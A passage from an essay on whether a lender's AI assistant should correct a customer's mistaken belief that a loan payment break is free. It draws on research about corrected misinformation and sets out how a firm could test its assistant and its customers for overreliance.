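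2. The belief matters to her decision.
3. The lender knows the truth.
4. Correcting her costs little.
5. Silence leaves her worse off.

These factual claims can't establish a duty without a moral principle. A modest one would be enough, such as that you should prevent a significant loss to someone you are helping if you can do so easily. A lender who says nothing is more like a shopkeeper who hears a customer say she is painting her garden fence and hands her indoor paint without comment. She has asked for help with a plan that the shopkeeper knows will fail. A critic might object that customers are responsible for reading their own contracts, just as a shopkeeper needn't mention the lower price next door, but that comparison leaves out the customer's request for help.

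The first premise is false if the assistant has misread the customer. By "free" she might have meant that the lender charges no fee for arranging the break. If she already knows about the interest, telling her that it will be £250 takes up a few seconds of her time. Wrongly telling her that she has misunderstood her loan is worse, and teaches her to ignore the assistant. The longer reply avoids this risk by stating the fact without saying that she is mistaken. When the customer's belief is unclear and the stakes are high, the assistant can ask her what she means.

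Some may object that the second premise is paternalistic because the lender is deciding what should matter to the customer. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good, as the lender would if it hid the payment break button. Telling her what the break costs doesn't interfere, because she can still take it and now knows what she is choosing. The objection is stronger against a reply that puts five paragraphs of warnings before the instructions, which might scare her out of taking a break she needs.

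**Crossing into regulated advice.** The lender knows its own interest rate and her balance, so the third premise is secure for a payment break. It weakens as questions move beyond the lender's products. The lender doesn't know whether her sister would lend her the money or how soon her hours will recover, and recommending one option over another could amount to regulated advice. The duty is therefore limited to facts the lender has, including the £250. That figure should come from the lender's own system, because a language model may get it wrong or repeat the customer's misconception.

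One extra sentence takes little time to read, but customers who have to read warnings about everything will get annoyed and stop reading. The lender can keep the fourth premise true by correcting only beliefs that are common and costly. In an invented example, suppose 10,000 customers a year ask for a three-month break on a loan like hers, and each spends five seconds reading the sentence about interest. That is about 14 hours of reading in total. If 4,000 of them had thought the break was free, and the sentence leads one in ten of those to take one month instead of three, those 400 customers save about £67,000 in interest between them.

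The duty as stated doesn't require a lender to identify vulnerable customers. Trying to do so from their spelling, age or spending would be intrusive and often wrong. Instead, the assistant corrects anyone who writes "I'd like the free payment break", whether or not they are vulnerable. When a mistake is very common, the lender can give the correct information to everyone. For example, it could state the cost in every reply about payment breaks, and a bank could tell every customer the purchase rate on a balance-transfer card.

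The fifth premise is the least certain. A customer in a panic might read only "adds about £250", abandon the break and miss her payments, and then saying nothing would have been better for her. That risk is a reason to test the wording and offer an alternative in the same message, but not to stay silent in general, especially if leaving a false belief unchallenged can strengthen it, as in the study by Ross and colleagues.

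The duty is weaker when the customer has a poor plan but hasn't misunderstood the facts. If she knows about the interest and wants to use the break to pay for a holiday, the lender has no mistake to correct.

### Why corrected beliefs linger

People who remember and accept a correction still use the false information when they reason, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard had caused it, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many still relied on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, such as why there was so much smoke.

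One explanation is that the correction left readers without a cause for the fire, so they went back to the one they knew. When the correction supplied another cause, the false one had less influence.

For the payment break, this suggests that "the break isn't free" is a weak correction, because it rejects the customer's idea of how a break works without replacing it. "Your payments stop but interest carries on" explains what happens during the three months, and the £250 figure helps her plan. The reply should also avoid repeating her phrase "free payment break" as a heading or button label.

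In Johnson and Seifert's experiment, people relied on false information as often when it was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later. The lender should still correct the customer before giving the steps, because she may stop reading once she has them. But it can't assume that one early correction is enough. She might accept in March that interest is building up and still budget in June as though she owed £5,000. A line on the confirmation screen and a message before payments restart would remind her of the interest when she is relying on the mistaken belief.

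The results from Ross and colleagues fit this caution. Belief in the misconceptions fell to around zero, which on their scale means neither agreement nor disagreement. A customer at zero no longer believes that the break is free, but she isn't sure that it costs £250 either.

### How a firm could test for overreliance

A lender can first test its assistant without customers, using questions that contain false beliefs. It might write 200 questions that each assume something untrue about its products, and 200 matching questions that don't. The first set shows how often the assistant misses a mistake, and the second shows how often it wrongly corrects questions that contain no mistake. Testers should vary how firmly the question states the belief, how fluent the writing is, and whether the belief appears in the first message or the fifth.

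This measures only the assistant, but overreliance also depends on the customer. To measure overreliance, the lender needs to observe people making decisions that have a known best answer. Planting false beliefs in real customers would be wrong, but volunteers can manage a fictional account and learn the truth afterwards. The lender could also follow Ross and colleagues and recruit people who already hold the belief. Each person would receive one randomly chosen version of the reply, then decide whether to take the break and for how long. Some replies should contain errors and others should be correct, so that the lender can see whether a design makes people reject every reply, including the correct ones.

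Satisfaction scores can't replace these decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing cars in which people preferred searching with a language model even when it led them to less accurate choices. Participants in Belton and colleagues' study also felt more confident as their judgement got worse. A lender that picked its design by customer ratings might well choose one that customers like but that misleads them.

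Results should be broken down by age, financial literacy and anxiety, because an average can hide a group that gained nothing. In a hypothetical example, a correction raises the share of customers who know the true cost a week later from 70% to 90% among those with high financial literacy, and from 30% to 35% among those with low literacy. Both groups improve, but the gap between them grows from 40 to 55 percentage points.

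Testing a design's effect on a small group of customers can be expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 50% to 40% among customers with low literacy, a trial needs roughly 385 of them for each version of the reply. If they make up one in five participants, comparing two versions takes about 3,850 people. It may be cheaper to recruit the group directly. Ayre, Taba and colleagues did this for health questions in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, analysing answers from 592 Australian adults without a university education. Their main outcome was what people intended to ask ChatGPT, whereas a lender would need to record what customers did.

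The analysis should also include people who gave up. In their second study, Ross and colleagues excluded 24% of those assigned to the corrective chatbot, partly for not writing enough relevant messages, but only 1% of those whose chatbot merely discussed the belief. Such exclusions are defensible when the question is whether a full conversation can change someone's mind, but a lender needs to know what happens to everyone who opens the chat, including customers who leave after reading one line.

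Some UK firms can already try this in the FCA's live testing programme, which examines how firms evaluate and monitor their AI systems. The first group includes NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI*. Once an assistant is live, a lender can't ethically withhold a correction it knows works just to have a comparison group. It can instead show two groups of customers different wordings of the correction, then check its accounts to see how many in each group were surprised by the £250, complained about it or missed the first payment after the break.
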